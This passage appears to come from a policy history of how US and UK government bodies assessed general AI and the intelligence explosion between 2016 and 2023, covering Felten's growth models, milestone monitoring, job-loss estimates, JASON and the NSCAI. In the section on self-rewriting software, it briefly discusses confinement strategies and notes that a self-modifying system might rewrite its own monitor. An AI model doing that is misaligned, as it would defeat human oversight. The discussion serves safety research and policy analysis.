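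If designing machines is like this, Felten reasoned, each gain in intelligence will speed up the next one only slightly. He assumed that the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a machine at level 10 improves by one point a year. Under Felten's rule, a machine at level 1,000 improves by only three points a year. If speed were proportional to intelligence itself, it would gain 100 points, and if speed rose with the square of intelligence, it would gain 10,000. Felten's rule gives growth barely faster than a straight line, the proportional rule gives exponential growth, and the square rule gives a literal singularity. Felten found diminishing returns "very plausible" from his knowledge of complexity theory, the study of how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. He admitted that nobody could know for sure,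 and put the burden of proof on those who expected an explosion.

Paul Christiano's reply to the first Princeton CITP post is relevant to this choice of rule. He pointed out that almost every measure of human output has grown at an increasing rate over long stretches of history, although growth has been roughly exponential since 1950. He added that this pattern matches the simplest economic models in which growth feeds on itself. In such models, more people have more ideas, and better ideas support more people. Good's loop has the same form, with machines in place of people.

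The human record seems a better guide here than chess. People wrote the chess programs, and no program wrote its successor, so chess ratings measure how extra computing power improves play in a fixed game and include no feedback loop. Felten used chess only to show that Good was wrong to call an intelligence explosion "unquestionable", and the example does show that.

Readers also objected to the measurement itself, because a quantity that rises in a straight line on one scale rises exponentially on another. In Freedom to Tinker's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten accepted this but defended the Elo scale as the natural one, since chess officials had chosen it for human players long before the argument about AI. He added that ratings would soon level off on either scale. A perfect player would rate about 3,600, by one estimate, and the best programs had reached 3,400 or 3,500, which left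 only a couple of years of growth. One reader, an international master at correspondence chess, thought AlphaZero, DeepMind's newest program, had already shown that earlier programs were further from perfect than people believed. Another doubted that any number could measure intelligence in chess, because people can observe only which player is better. Felten granted that this was arguably right for chess, but said error rates were a clearer measure for many other tasks.

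Freedom to Tinker's *Singularity Skepticism 4* presents a simple model of a task in which a right answer is worth more than a wrong one. People make errors at a constant rate, while the machine's error rate falls exponentially. People keep doing the task until the machine makes fewer errors than they do, so the machine adds nothing before then. After that, the value of the answers rises quickly and then flattens as errors approach zero.

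The ImageNet figures in the White House report can show how this works. The best program's error rate fell by about 39% a year between 2011 and 2015, while the human rate stayed at 5%. Counting a right answer as one and a wrong answer as zero, and assuming that the same rate of improvement continued:

| Year | Machine errors per 100 | Right answers per 100 from whichever is better |
|---|---|---|
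| 2011 | 26 | 95 (people) |
| 2013 | 9.5 | 95 (people) |
| 2015 | 3.5 | 96.5 (machine) |
| 2017 | 1.3 | 98.7 (machine) |
| 2019 | 0.5 | 99.5 (machine) |

The machine becomes more accurate than people during 2014. Cutting its error rate from 26 to 5 percent before then makes no difference to users, and about nine-tenths of the possible gain comes in the five years afterward. Felten concluded that AI's effect on a single task resembles one step up, with little change before or after.

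The step is small here because people already got 95 answers in 100 right. Suppose instead that people succeed at a task only 5 times in 100, and that the machine's errors fall by the same 39% a year once it matches them. Five years later it would succeed about 92 times in 100, more than eighteen times the human rate. Many of the tasks that matter for Good's argument, such as designing a better computer, may be more like this one. For those tasks, Felten's model would describe a sudden and very large jump, though improvement would still level off.

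A reader made a related objection under the post. In chess, a quick change from machines less useful than people to nearly perfect machines would be only a curiosity, but the same change in most fields at once would change human life, and Felten himself had defined the singularity that way. The reader added that the new methods were already spreading from games to very different problems. Felten had said that his model was incomplete, since a better answer to one task might help with others and people might want more of something that improved. He left the question of how tasks are connected to a later post. The claim that the case for an explosion lacks support still has defenders, including Thorstad (2024), who argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case depends on assumptions about growth that its leading philosophical advocates have not justified.

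A government that needs 15 years to prepare for an intelligence explosion can't wait until someone proves that one is coming, though in an academic dispute it is reasonable to put the burden of proof on believers.

### The milestones and the plan to watch for them

A government can safely wait if it gets enough warning, and the council planned to watch for signs of general AI. Officials had asked researchers how they would recognise that it was approaching. Some expected narrow systems to broaden until one system could handle many loosely defined tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning. Others expected the field's separate methods to merge. Still others looked for solutions to particular technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a machine uses what it learned in one task to learn another much faster. For example, a program trained to translate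 English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or even to write poetry in Russian.

These milestones are more useful than a date because officials could check them, and the later history of AI allows a test of each. But none came with an estimate of how long before general AI it would occur. If a milestone occurs five years before general AI and preparation takes 15, the government starts preparing ten years too late. The housecleaning robot might not arrive before general AI, because the council defined general AI by cognitive tasks, and a machine could match people at those while still unable to make a bed. There is also no obvious point at which an official could say that the merging of methods had happened.

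The National Science and Technology Council turned the idea into three recommendations:

- Recommendation 10 asked its own AI subcommittee to monitor the field, report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones, and update the list as expert opinion changed. It was also to consider reporting to the public.
- Recommendation 11 asked the government to monitor AI in other countries.
- Recommendation 12 asked industry to keep the government informed, including about milestones that it might reach soon.

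The council also suggested methods such as surveying experts regularly to see how their opinions change, running forecasting contests with money at stake, and analysing trends in publications and patents.

Someone entirely sure that general AI was decades away would have had little need for most of these recommendations. They make more sense as a precaution in case the forecast was wrong. Agrawal and Goldfarb read them that way, and thought the council was worried that sudden large advances were likely, perhaps abroad or inside companies. The council did want "early warning" of changes elsewhere, but nothing it wrote went as far as calling such advances likely.

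The weakest part was the reliance on companies to report their own progress. Most basic research in 2016 came from universities and from commercial laboratories that published their results, but the council warned that competition might make the laboratories more secretive and progress harder to monitor. It proposed asking them to volunteer the information, which a company close to a milestone would have the strongest reason to withhold.

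### What became of the monitoring

President Trump took office in January 2017, three months after the report came out. The subcommittee continued under his administration. *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, a *New York Times* article from early 2018, reported that Michael Kratsios, who was running the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was meeting with a committee from the Obama years that coordinated AI policy. But the office had no director and four other senior posts were empty, and AI experts told the newspaper that the administration had done little to carry out its predecessor's plans. Jack Clark, who led policy work at OpenAI, saw small initiatives inside the government but no central strategy.

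In 2018 the administration created a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of senior research officials. That June NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, announced that the administration had also revived the earlier subcommittee to carry out the Select Committee's decisions. In 2016 the subcommittee's job had included watching for important technical milestones. The Select Committee's charter from the National Science and Technology Council lists other duties, such as coordinating research among agencies, setting priorities, promoting competitiveness and improving access to federal data. It does not mention milestones or general AI, and it limits contact with private-sector groups to occasional advice.

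The committee's second meeting followed the charter. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018) records discussions of research funding, data, computing and training. Members planned to track how agencies carried out the government's research plan, but the regular milestone reports of Recommendation 10 seem to have dropped off the agenda. Officials may have briefed each other privately on technical progress, and intelligence agencies may have followed foreign work in secret.

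Congress later revived part of the idea. A law of 1 January 2021 created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, an outside committee to advise the president. One of the 13 subjects the law assigns it is the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". The law required a first report within a year and another at least every three years, which is slow for an early-warning system.

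That summer, outside experts were still asking governments to build what the council had recommended in 2016. Whittlestone and Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) proposed that governments invest in measuring the capabilities and effects of AI systems, because governments lacked detailed information about a technology that was moving faster than they could. Clark, who had complained to the *New York Times* three years earlier, had since moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. The new advisory committee's 26 members did not meet until May 2022, according to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee's *NIST NAIAC Report Year 1* (2023), four months after the law's deadline for their first report.

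## The White House research plan and jobs report of 2016

In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council argued that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, but it wanted the government to fund research on longer-term AI. Its companion *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) sets out that research. A second companion, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), came out on 20 December and deals with jobs. Both companions treat general AI as a long way off. The *Strategic Plan* gives this as a reason to start funding research early, while *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* treats it as a limit on how much change the job market might have to absorb, and leaves general AI out of almost all its figures.

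### The task force and its instructions

On 15 June 2016 the council's AI subcommittee asked NITRD, the federal computing research programme, to write a national research strategy. NITRD set up a task force of research officials, co-chaired by Lynne Parker and Jason Matheny. Parker ran the division for intelligent systems at the National Science Foundation, a large funder of university research. Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The other ten members came from bodies such as NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Security Agency. Five of the twelve, including Matheny, worked in defence, intelligence or homeland security. The plan's cover letter is dated 13 October, just under four months after the request.

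The subcommittee told the task force to concentrate on research that industry was unlikely to fund. Companies tend to neglect discoveries that everyone can use, because they can't charge for them, and the task force assumed that companies would underfund parts of AI for this reason even as commercial investment grew. The plan did not set budgets, recommend a level of future spending, or direct any agency's research. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015.

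### General AI as a long-term research goal

The task force's definition of general AI was close to the council's. It wrote that "there is no general consensus" on timing but that most AI researchers believed general AI was "still decades away". This describes less agreement than the main report did, and it fits better with that report's footnote, in which expert estimates started at 2030. The task force, too, cited no survey or other source.

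The task force divided the history of AI into waves. In the first, programmers wrote rules by hand, and in the second, which began in the 2000s, machines learned from data. It thought the field might be at the start of a third wave, aimed at systems that can explain themselves and handle a broader range of tasks. It listed the years in which machines first beat people at chess (1997), the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (2011), Atari games (2013), image and speech recognition (2015) and Go (2016), and said such milestones seemed to be coming faster. But every item on the list is a narrow skill, and the task force said that little progress had been made in general AI.

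The forecast of "decades" strengthened the case for federal money. The task force said research can take ten years or more to pay off, and gave the World Wide Web and deep learning as examples of ideas that began in the 1960s and needed 30 years of further work. For deep learning, 50 years would be closer, since the boom began around 2010. On this reasoning, governments should fund such research because companies that need profits within a few years won't, and the further away general AI is, the more public support it needs.

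The weak point is the assumption about industry. GoodAI, a company building a general system, and a researcher at OpenAI had both written to the White House that summer. If private groups would pay for general AI, government money was needed less for building it than for whatever those groups would neglect, such as safety. The task force did not draw this distinction for general AI.

The research plan also said little about what the research would consist of. Its passage on general AI goes little further than the question of how lessons from narrow AI might improve general AI, and vice versa. A neighbouring passage on "human-like AI" is more concrete. A master Go player has played only a few thousand games, while a person would need hundreds of years to play as many as AlphaGo needed for its training. People can also learn from a handful of examples, from instruction or by watching someone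 else. The task force wanted basic research to close that gap, a goal specific enough for an agency to base a funding programme on.

### Research on software that rewrites itself

The task force discussed self-improving systems directly. Under the heading of long-term safety and value alignment, it wrote that AI systems "may eventually become capable of 'recursive self-improvement'", meaning that the software itself, and no longer its human programmers, would make substantial changes to its code. This creates a particular problem for testing. An engineer who checks version 1 of a program learns little about version 20 if the program wrote the versions in between. The task force called for four kinds of research:

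- Self-monitoring architectures would check whether a system's behaviour still matches its designers' original goals.
- Confinement strategies would keep a system from getting out while people evaluate it.
- Value learning would let a system infer what its users want, so that programmers need not write it all down.
- Value frameworks "provably resistant to self-modification" would come with a mathematical guarantee that the system's values survive its own rewriting.

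The last item addresses a weakness in the first. A monitor is also software, so a system that can rewrite itself might rewrite the monitor too. A proof would fix this if anyone could produce one, but the task force did not say how to do so.

The passage has no footnotes, but the safety chapter that contains it opens with a note citing four works. They are *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google and elsewhere, which is the source of the cleaning robot that hides its mess; a set of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark; an article by Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz on the rise of concern about AI; and a survey of responses to catastrophic risk from general AI. In its chapter on ethics, the task force also quoted the research priorities that the Future of Life Institute had published with an open letter. The notes cite neither I. J. Good nor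 Nick Bostrom. The planners had evidently read the people who worked on AI safety, including some who worried about catastrophe, and adopted a research agenda from them without the argument for an intelligence explosion.

This is consistent with the council's doubts about an intelligence explosion. The task force's definition requires only that software make large changes to itself. Each round of changes might bring a smaller gain than the last, as Felten later argued it would, so no explosion would follow. But software that improves itself slowly could still drift from its designers' goals, so the research would be useful even if Felten was right.

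The passage also shows one place where fears of superintelligence would change policy, despite the council's claim that they made almost no difference to it. An official worried only about privacy and drones would have little reason to fund a value framework that survives self-modification. The plan devotes a single paragraph to research that only the longer-term worry could justify. The task force ended with two recommendations, one for a framework to coordinate agencies' research and one for a study of the AI workforce. Neither assigned any agency to work on long-term safety.

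### Furman and the worry about too little AI

Economists had more influence on the jobs report. The first of its five signatories was Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers. The others included John Holdren and Megan Smith, who had signed the October letter. The new letter repeats the October sentence on general AI but calls its arrival within 20 years "unlikely" instead of "very unlikely". The signatories did not explain the change, which may have been only an editor's choice. The two phrases suggest different odds, but the report's estimates do not reflect a higher chance.

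Furman had already given his view in a speech at New York University on 7 July. The Executive Office of the President quotes him as saying that his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough" of it. He was concerned about productivity, the value that an hour of work produces, and saw more automation as part of the solution. US productivity had grown 2.5% a year in the decade after 1995 but only 1.0% a year in the decade after 2005, and growth had slowed in 30 of 31 advanced economies. Over 20 years, the faster rate raises output per hour by 64% and the slower one by 22%.

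The Washington Examiner's *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016) reported that Furman rejected both the very gloomy and the very hopeful views of automation. He said that labour markets could adjust, but warned that inequality might grow and some people might drop out of work if policy was poor.

In a passage that the jobs report reprints, Furman also opposed replacing existing welfare programmes with a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. He thought automation would create good jobs rather than make most people unemployable, but that some workers would lack the skills for those jobs or have trouble finding them, so the government should train these workers and help them search. He thought a basic income meant "giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining employed".

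This argument depends on what machines will be unable to do. If a machine can learn any mental job as well as a person, it can probably learn the new jobs that automation creates, so training helps much less. People might still find work if machines are scarce or expensive, but their wages could be very low. Furman's case for training over cash is strong for a world without general AI, but he gave no reason to expect it to hold once general AI exists.

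### The job-loss estimates

The Executive Office of the President used estimates that automation threatened between 9% and 47% of US jobs over the next decade or two, a period within the 20 years in which its letter called general AI unlikely. The higher figure came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who asked AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could replace and combined the answers with data on what occupations involve and how many people work in them. Researchers at the OECD objected that machines replace tasks, and that most occupations include some tasks machines cannot do. Judging jobs by their tasks, they found that only 9% were at risk of disappearing completely.

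The fivefold gap comes from a disagreement about how to count jobs, not about when general AI might arrive. The higher figure accounts only for technology that its forecasters could foresee.

The government's economists used the task-based method to make their own estimate for self-driving vehicles. They listed occupations that consist mostly of driving and estimated what share of the jobs in each was at risk. For drivers of heavy trucks, the share was 80% to 100% of about 1.68 million jobs. For school bus drivers, it was only 30% to 40% of about 506,000, because someone still has to look after the children. Across six groups of drivers, they estimated that automation might eliminate or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million of 3.7 million jobs. They did not subtract any new jobs that the technology might create, and they warned that the changes could take years or decades.

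To put the national figures in context, the team noted that shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6% of US jobs every three months, while others create slightly more. It concluded that the economy had repeatedly handled change on this scale, although a lot would depend on how fast the losses came and whether they fell on a few occupations. Spreading the highest estimate evenly over different periods shows how much that conclusion depends on time:

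| Period over which 47% of jobs disappear | Jobs lost every three months | Compared with the usual 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.6% | one-tenth as many |
| 10 years | 1.2% | one-fifth as many |
| 5 years | 2.4% | two-fifths as many |
| 2 years | 5.9% | about as many |

Spread over 20 years, even the alarming estimate adds only a tenth to normal job turnover. Over two years, it doubles turnover, and the newly unemployed would be looking for work in occupations that no longer existed. The comparison also understates the harm over longer periods, since a waiter who loses a job when one restaurant closes can usually find the same job at another.

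The time needed to retrain workers also depends on how many jobs are lost. The team considered raising federal spending on job training from $3 billion to $18 billion a year, which would match Germany's spending as a share of national output. At $6,000 a person, the extra money would train 2.5 million people a year. About 150 million Americans had jobs in 2016, so retraining 9% of them would take five to six years. Retraining 47% would take 28 years, longer than the period over which those jobs were predicted to disappear.

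The forecast also shaped the report's account of which workers would lose out. Drawing on Frey and Osborne, the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that automation threatened 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour but only 4% of those paying over $40. The team expected work that needs creativity, social skill, general knowledge or manual dexterity to thrive. A general AI would by definition have all of these abilities except dexterity. It could therefore threaten lawyers and economists as easily as cashiers, which would make an emphasis on education much harder to defend.

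### The end of work as a side scenario

The team discussed something close to general AI in a box headed "The End of Work?". It wrote that earlier machines had replaced muscle or routine calculation, but AI might replace intelligence, and people's remaining advantages would probably erode over time. In the extreme case, the economy would no longer need much human labour, and society would have to distribute its output by some means other than wages. The team called this scenario "speculative", the word the council had used for superintelligence in October, and included it to encourage discussion. It gave no probability or date.

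The scenarios that the team did plan for are less extreme. In the mildest, AI has no large new effects and the job market continues on its recent path. In the most severe, change accelerates and many more workers need help and retraining because their skills lose value, but they can acquire new ones. The report's last section on policy, "Preparing for all contingencies", is a single paragraph. If job losses went far beyond anything in economic history, the team wrote, the government might consider programmes to create jobs, more training, a stronger safety net or further measures against inequality. These are mostly larger versions of what the team already recommended, and none of them is a way to share out income when there is little work.

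The economists had some justification for this. Predicting the effects of the next ten years was hard enough, and most of their proposals, such as better unemployment insurance, would have been worthwhile without any AI. They made this point themselves, and the council reasoned in much the same way about superintelligence. But they also recommended preparing for a range of outcomes because prediction is difficult, and that is a reason to include unlikely outcomes with very large effects. They could leave that scenario as a topic for discussion only because they believed there would be plenty of time to discuss it.

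### The 2019 and 2023 editions of the research plan

The Trump administration revised the research plan in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). Nearly 50 people and organisations answered a request for comments, and none asked the government to remove any of the seven original strategies. The common themes the council found in the comments included fairness, data sets and the workforce, but not general AI. The council kept all seven strategies and added an eighth on partnerships with industry, universities and allies. It also kept the headings on general-purpose AI and on long-term safety and value alignment. Its new material on safety was about robust and trustworthy systems.

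The Biden administration's edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, appeared in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The council judged the 2019 strategies broadly valid and added a ninth, on international collaboration. It now called for research to measure and manage the risks of generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. The old heading "Pursuing research on general-purpose artificial intelligence" became "Pursuing Research on Scalable General-Purpose AI Systems". In the 2016 plan, "scalable" had appeared in a separate passage about teams of AI systems working together, so the council seems to have combined the two subjects.

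In the safety chapter, two broad headings, "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI", replaced the one on long-term safety and value alignment. This is weak evidence that the council had lost interest in the topic, since research on self-modifying systems would fit under "Building Safe AI".

Nikunj Oza of NASA, a member of the 2016 task force, and Faisal D'Souza, its technical coordinator, were on the 2023 writing team. The working group on AI research that the task force had suggested also existed by then. The National Science and Technology Council still listed watching for important milestones in the technology among the duties of its subcommittee on machine learning and AI.

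## US defence and security advisers: JASON in 2017 and the National Security Commission on AI in 2021

In the summer of 2016, while the White House was holding its workshops, the Defense Department asked JASON, the panel of scientists that advises it, about general AI. JASON heard briefings in June and July and reported the following January. In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), it argued that general AI was making little progress and mattered little to defence. The report's findings include no date for general AI, not even an estimate as loose as the White House's "decades".

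### What the Defense Department asked

The department had a practical reason for its interest. Its statement of work noted that self-driving cars, planetary probes and similar machines performed reasonably well in narrow, well-specified settings but adapted poorly to open and uncertain ones, which matter most to an army. To build versatile machines, it said, "we must develop the science base" for general AI. It then put four questions to JASON:

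| The department's question | JASON's answer |
|---|---|
| Have the breakthroughs happened that a general intelligence would need to acquire and organise knowledge? | Generally, no. AI was still advancing one domain at a time. |
| Can researchers build elements of general intelligence for reasoning and planning in open, uncertain settings? | Deep learning worked in some open settings, such as city driving, but without any elements of general intelligence. |
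| Do scientists understand social cognition well enough to build machines that users trust and that can represent users' goals? | No on trust. Considerable potential on goals. |
| Can people trust and verify AI agents, given the concerns in a 2015 open letter on AI? | Methods for verifying them were immature. |

All four questions are about the state of the science in 2016. The department did not ask when general AI might arrive, or what it would mean for the United States if another country built it first.

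JASON lists 17 people who briefed it, all from universities and government except Peter Norvig of Google. Some were close to the White House's work. Lynne Parker was co-chairing the task force on the federal research plan, and Thomas Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted a workshop. At least six of the talks had general or human-level AI in their titles, including one by Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2014 warning with Stephen Hawking. JASON saw only unclassified basic research, so its findings do not cover anything the department was developing itself.

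### General AI as a small field

JASON gave two definitions of general AI. One, which Secrecy News' *Artificial Intelligence "Jolted" by Success* (2017) emphasised, was based on long-term goals. The other was borrowed from Wikipedia and close to the White House's. JASON's argument about weapons depends on the first. JASON described an unmanned strike aircraft that could land on a carrier, an unmanned ship that tracked submarines, and a South Korean sentry robot that could demand a password and shoot. People called such machines autonomous, but JASON thought they followed complicated rules and had no goals of their own. It considered them "not even a small step" towards general AI, and it thought the department's phrase "autonomous weapons" might be adding to the public's confusion.

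JASON's point about the sentry robot is fair, but its treatment of general AI as a field of research is harder to defend. It described general AI as a small area by number of researchers and funding, and classed it as a minor part of one branch of AI, knowledge representation and reasoning. This equates progress towards general AI with progress by the few people who say they are working on it. But general AI is also a possible result of research, and a much larger group of researchers could reach it while working on something else.

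One illustration in JASON's 2017 report is a street scene in which a computer can pick out a person playing the accordion, estimate how another person is standing, and reconstruct a partly hidden bench. No system in 2016 could discuss whether one of the people would put money in the musician's tip bag. JASON saw "no clear, bright line" between the two kinds of ability, and thought that a data set covering enough of human activity might let deep learning discuss the tip bag plausibly. If so, the main obstacle was data, and deep learning, which JASON called revolutionary, might produce general abilities without any separate advance in general AI research. Yet JASON wrote in its introduction that deep learning might affect general AI "only modestly".

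### Why JASON called the fears uninformed

JASON wrote that "to most computer scientists" the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed". It argued that these fears did not match the directions in which AI research was moving fastest and came from dire predictions about general AI, one small area of the field. In support, it quoted the reassuring conclusion of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence.

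None of this contradicts Hawking's remark to the BBC, which JASON itself quotes, that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". The remark is about what could happen if someone built general AI, and it gives no date. Evidence that nobody was about to build general AI is a good answer to someone who expects it soon, but it doesn't show that general AI would be safe. The panel JASON quoted had studied the period to 2030, so its findings could not settle a dispute about the longer term either.

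JASON also offered no survey to support its claim about most computer scientists. In its question to JASON, the department had described the signers of the open letter as "many leading AI researchers and scientists from other disciplines", who are hard to dismiss as uninformed. The department asked whether AI agents would perform correctly and whether anyone could check. The signers had suggested the agents might not, and JASON largely shared that concern.

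JASON used an experiment on a network that labels photographs to show how such networks can fail. The network was 57.7% confident that a picture showed a panda. Researchers calculated which tiny changes to the pixels would push the network most directly towards "gibbon" and applied them too faintly for people to notice. The network then labelled the same panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. JASON argued that such pockets of error will always exist, because a network with millions or billions of learned parameters responds to far more possible inputs than anyone can test. It said that such mistakes might be acceptable in some commercial products but probably not in weapons.

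### Timing and relevance

JASON saw "no present signs" of a revolution in general AI to match the one in narrow AI, and it judged general AI to be "at most a small part of AI's relevance" to the defence mission. The second claim does not seem to depend on a forecast. JASON supported it with the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon's plan for keeping a technological lead over its rivals. The plan called for machines that react faster than people, software that helps commanders decide, aids for soldiers in combat, cooperation between crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and networked weapons, none of which needed general AI.

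But the Pentagon had designed that strategy around technology it expected to have, so the same forecast partly explains why the strategy did not depend on general AI. JASON also wrote that general AI would be of self-evident importance to the department "if it were to advance significantly", so it was irrelevant only while it remained a distant prospect.

If a general AI would be worth a hundred times as much to the military as all its narrow AI, a 2% chance of getting one within the planning period would be worth twice as much as the narrow AI. A 0.1% chance would be worth a tenth as much. JASON may have believed that the chance was that low, or that general AI would be worth much less than this, but it stated neither.

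Planners can study the effects of general AI without forecasting its arrival. The Washington security think tank CNAS (2026) did so by assuming that general AI is imminent or already exists and asking how it would affect competition between the United States and China. JASON's brief did not include such an exercise, and JASON did not suggest one.

### What JASON recommended

JASON advised that the department's research portfolio in general AI "should be modest", because the area was not advancing rapidly. It thought AI that assists people was much more promising and deserved significant support. It also wanted the department to employ knowledgeable staff to track and fund the fastest-moving areas of AI, and to help make AI an engineering discipline whose products people can test, maintain and trust.

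This is mostly sensible for a research budget, because money achieves more where researchers know what to try next, and in 2016 nobody had a clear route to general AI. The work on reliability would also have been useful to people who feared superintelligence, although they would have wanted more.

JASON's own history of neural networks shows the weakness of its rule of funding whatever moves fastest. It took more than 20 years for neural networks to get enough data and fast enough chips, and an adviser who applied the rule in 1995 would have told the Pentagon to spend modestly on them. JASON called the successes of deep learning "unforeseen" and admitted that nobody can be certain a field making little progress will stay that way, but it did not apply that caution to general AI.

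Progress towards general AI was also hard to recognise. JASON observed that the boundary between existing AI and general AI "keeps being shifted by AI successes". According to a 1997 *New York Times* article, a computer victory over a human Go champion would show that AI was becoming as good as the real thing. When AlphaGo won in 2016, JASON attributed the result to neural networks, a huge search through possible moves and learning by trial and error, with no breakthrough in general cognition. This explanation was accurate and gave good reason to distrust Go as a test. But JASON proposed no better test, so the staff who were to track AI would have had no agreed sign that general AI was getting closer.

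### What Congress's researchers told lawmakers

The Congressional Research Service, which writes impartial briefings for members of Congress, gave them a firmer forecast. Its *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) stated that experts "generally agree that it will be many decades" before general AI arrives.

The Congressional Research Service's only source for its estimate of "many decades" was three pages of the October 2016 White House report. That report gave "at least decades" as a minimum, and its footnote included estimates of an earlier arrival, which the Service left out. A member of Congress would reasonably have concluded that general AI was unlikely before about 2050.

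The forecast appears in the briefing's section on definitions. It is not used in the discussion of issues for Congress, which include research funding, oversight, autonomous weapons, Chinese investment, data and cybersecurity. The analysts did discuss people losing control, but they attributed it to speed. If machines on both sides react faster than people can decide, a war could escalate before anyone can stop it, and narrow AI would be enough for that.

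The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, as updated in November 2019, repeats the forecast almost word for word. The same passage updates the figure for the Pentagon's unclassified spending on AI, which rose from just over $600 million in the 2016 budget year to $927 million in 2020. A forecast in a definitions section is easy to carry over, since no recommendation depends on it and there is little reason to check it.

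### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the defence authorisation law for 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Its 15 members also included Eric Horvitz, who had convened the 2009 panel on long-term AI, and Jason Matheny, who had co-chaired the 2016 research plan. JASON had heard from one person in industry, whereas executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle sat on the commission and helped write its advice. Their involvement was useful because both bodies had noticed that frontier research was becoming too expensive for most universities.

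The commission published its final report in March 2021, four years after JASON's. In between, OpenAI built GPT-3, a very large neural network trained to predict the next word in text. The commission cited the GPT-3 paper in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the report. "Forecasting the future of AI is difficult," it wrote, adding that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems that write text almost indistinguishable from a person's. JASON heard its briefings in 2016, five years before the commission's report.

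In that passage, the commission did not estimate how many years away general AI was. This was better calibrated than "many decades", because AI had surprised experts twice in ten years, first with image recognition and then with language. But lawmakers deciding whether to prepare for general AI learned only that its arrival was hard to predict.

The commission did discuss general AI as a direction for research. The last of its five research frontiers for the next decade is titled "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". That section opens by saying that AI so far has had "narrow and deep competencies" fundamentally distinct from those of people. The word "more" suggests that generality comes in degrees, whereas JASON had treated general AI as a separate field. If so, ordinary AI research can increase generality, and officials can measure how far it has gone. A January 2021 draft of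 the final report also connects the two, expecting new ways of learning to help systems handle tasks beyond their original scope and move towards common sense.

The commission seems to have missed how far GPT-3 had already gone in that direction. In a footnote on the limits of machine learning, it wrote that systems are trained for narrow tasks, fail to generalise to related ones and need large amounts of labelled data. Two notes later it cited the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on unlabelled text, and the same network could then translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples of each task. In 2016 researchers had told the White House that one method doing the work of several would be a sign of approaching general AI, and JASON had speculated about what a broad enough data set might do. The commission correctly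 presented GPT-3 as an advance in language, but it did not mention that one network could do so many tasks, which mattered most for a forecast of general AI.

The commission's urgency came from competition and a lack of preparation. Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that Americans "have not yet grappled with" how profoundly AI would affect their economy and security. The January draft warned that a competitor was determined to overtake the United States and called for leadership from the White House. The commission's deadlines were for adopting AI. It wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI by 2025, and according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, it wanted intelligence agencies to try to automate many tasks fully by 2030. The government could do most of that with the AI it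 already had.

JASON's low opinion of general AI and the commission's uncertainty about it led to similar priorities: use narrow AI, make it reliable, and stay ahead of rivals. The commission wanted a national effort, whereas JASON had addressed one department's research budget. The commission was temporary, so it could not follow up its own remark about how badly people had forecast AI. Congress had left that job to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which had yet to meet.

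## The UK Government Office for Science and later British documents, 2016 to 2021

In November 2016, a month after the White House judged that general AI was at least decades away, the UK's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, published a paper on artificial intelligence that mentioned neither general AI nor superintelligence. Parliament considered general AI several times over the next two years but mostly set the question aside. In 2021 the government announced that it took the long-term risk of general AI seriously.

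### What Walport's paper left out

An annex explains most of the omission. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote there that it intended "to look ahead 3-5 years" and find issues for the government's wider discussions about data. The expert meetings took place in early 2016, so that period ended in 2021 at the latest. Someone who expected general AI in 2030, the earliest date in the White House's range of expert opinion, would still have left it out of a paper that looked only that far ahead. The omission is therefore poor evidence of when Walport thought general AI would arrive. He may have thought it was decades away, or had no view.

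The subject was also fairly narrow. The paper grew out of a seminar on legal and ethical issues that Walport chaired with Mark Sedwill, the top official at the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration. GO-Science then consulted experts about the problems that government use of machine learning would cause. A second annex describes these meetings. Technologists, scientists and legal scholars attended a British Academy roundtable, while social researchers, law professors and companies that sell AI to the public sector attended a closed workshop at Nesta, an innovation foundation. GO-Science also talked to campaigners for digital democracy, the Royal Society's machine learning team, Microsoft researchers and members of Cambridge's computing laboratory.

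These were good people to ask about consent, profiling and liability, which take up much of the paper. The annex does not name DeepMind, which wanted to build a general learning machine, or the centres in Oxford and Cambridge that studied catastrophic risks from AI. GO-Science did not list everyone who came, so some of their staff may have attended.

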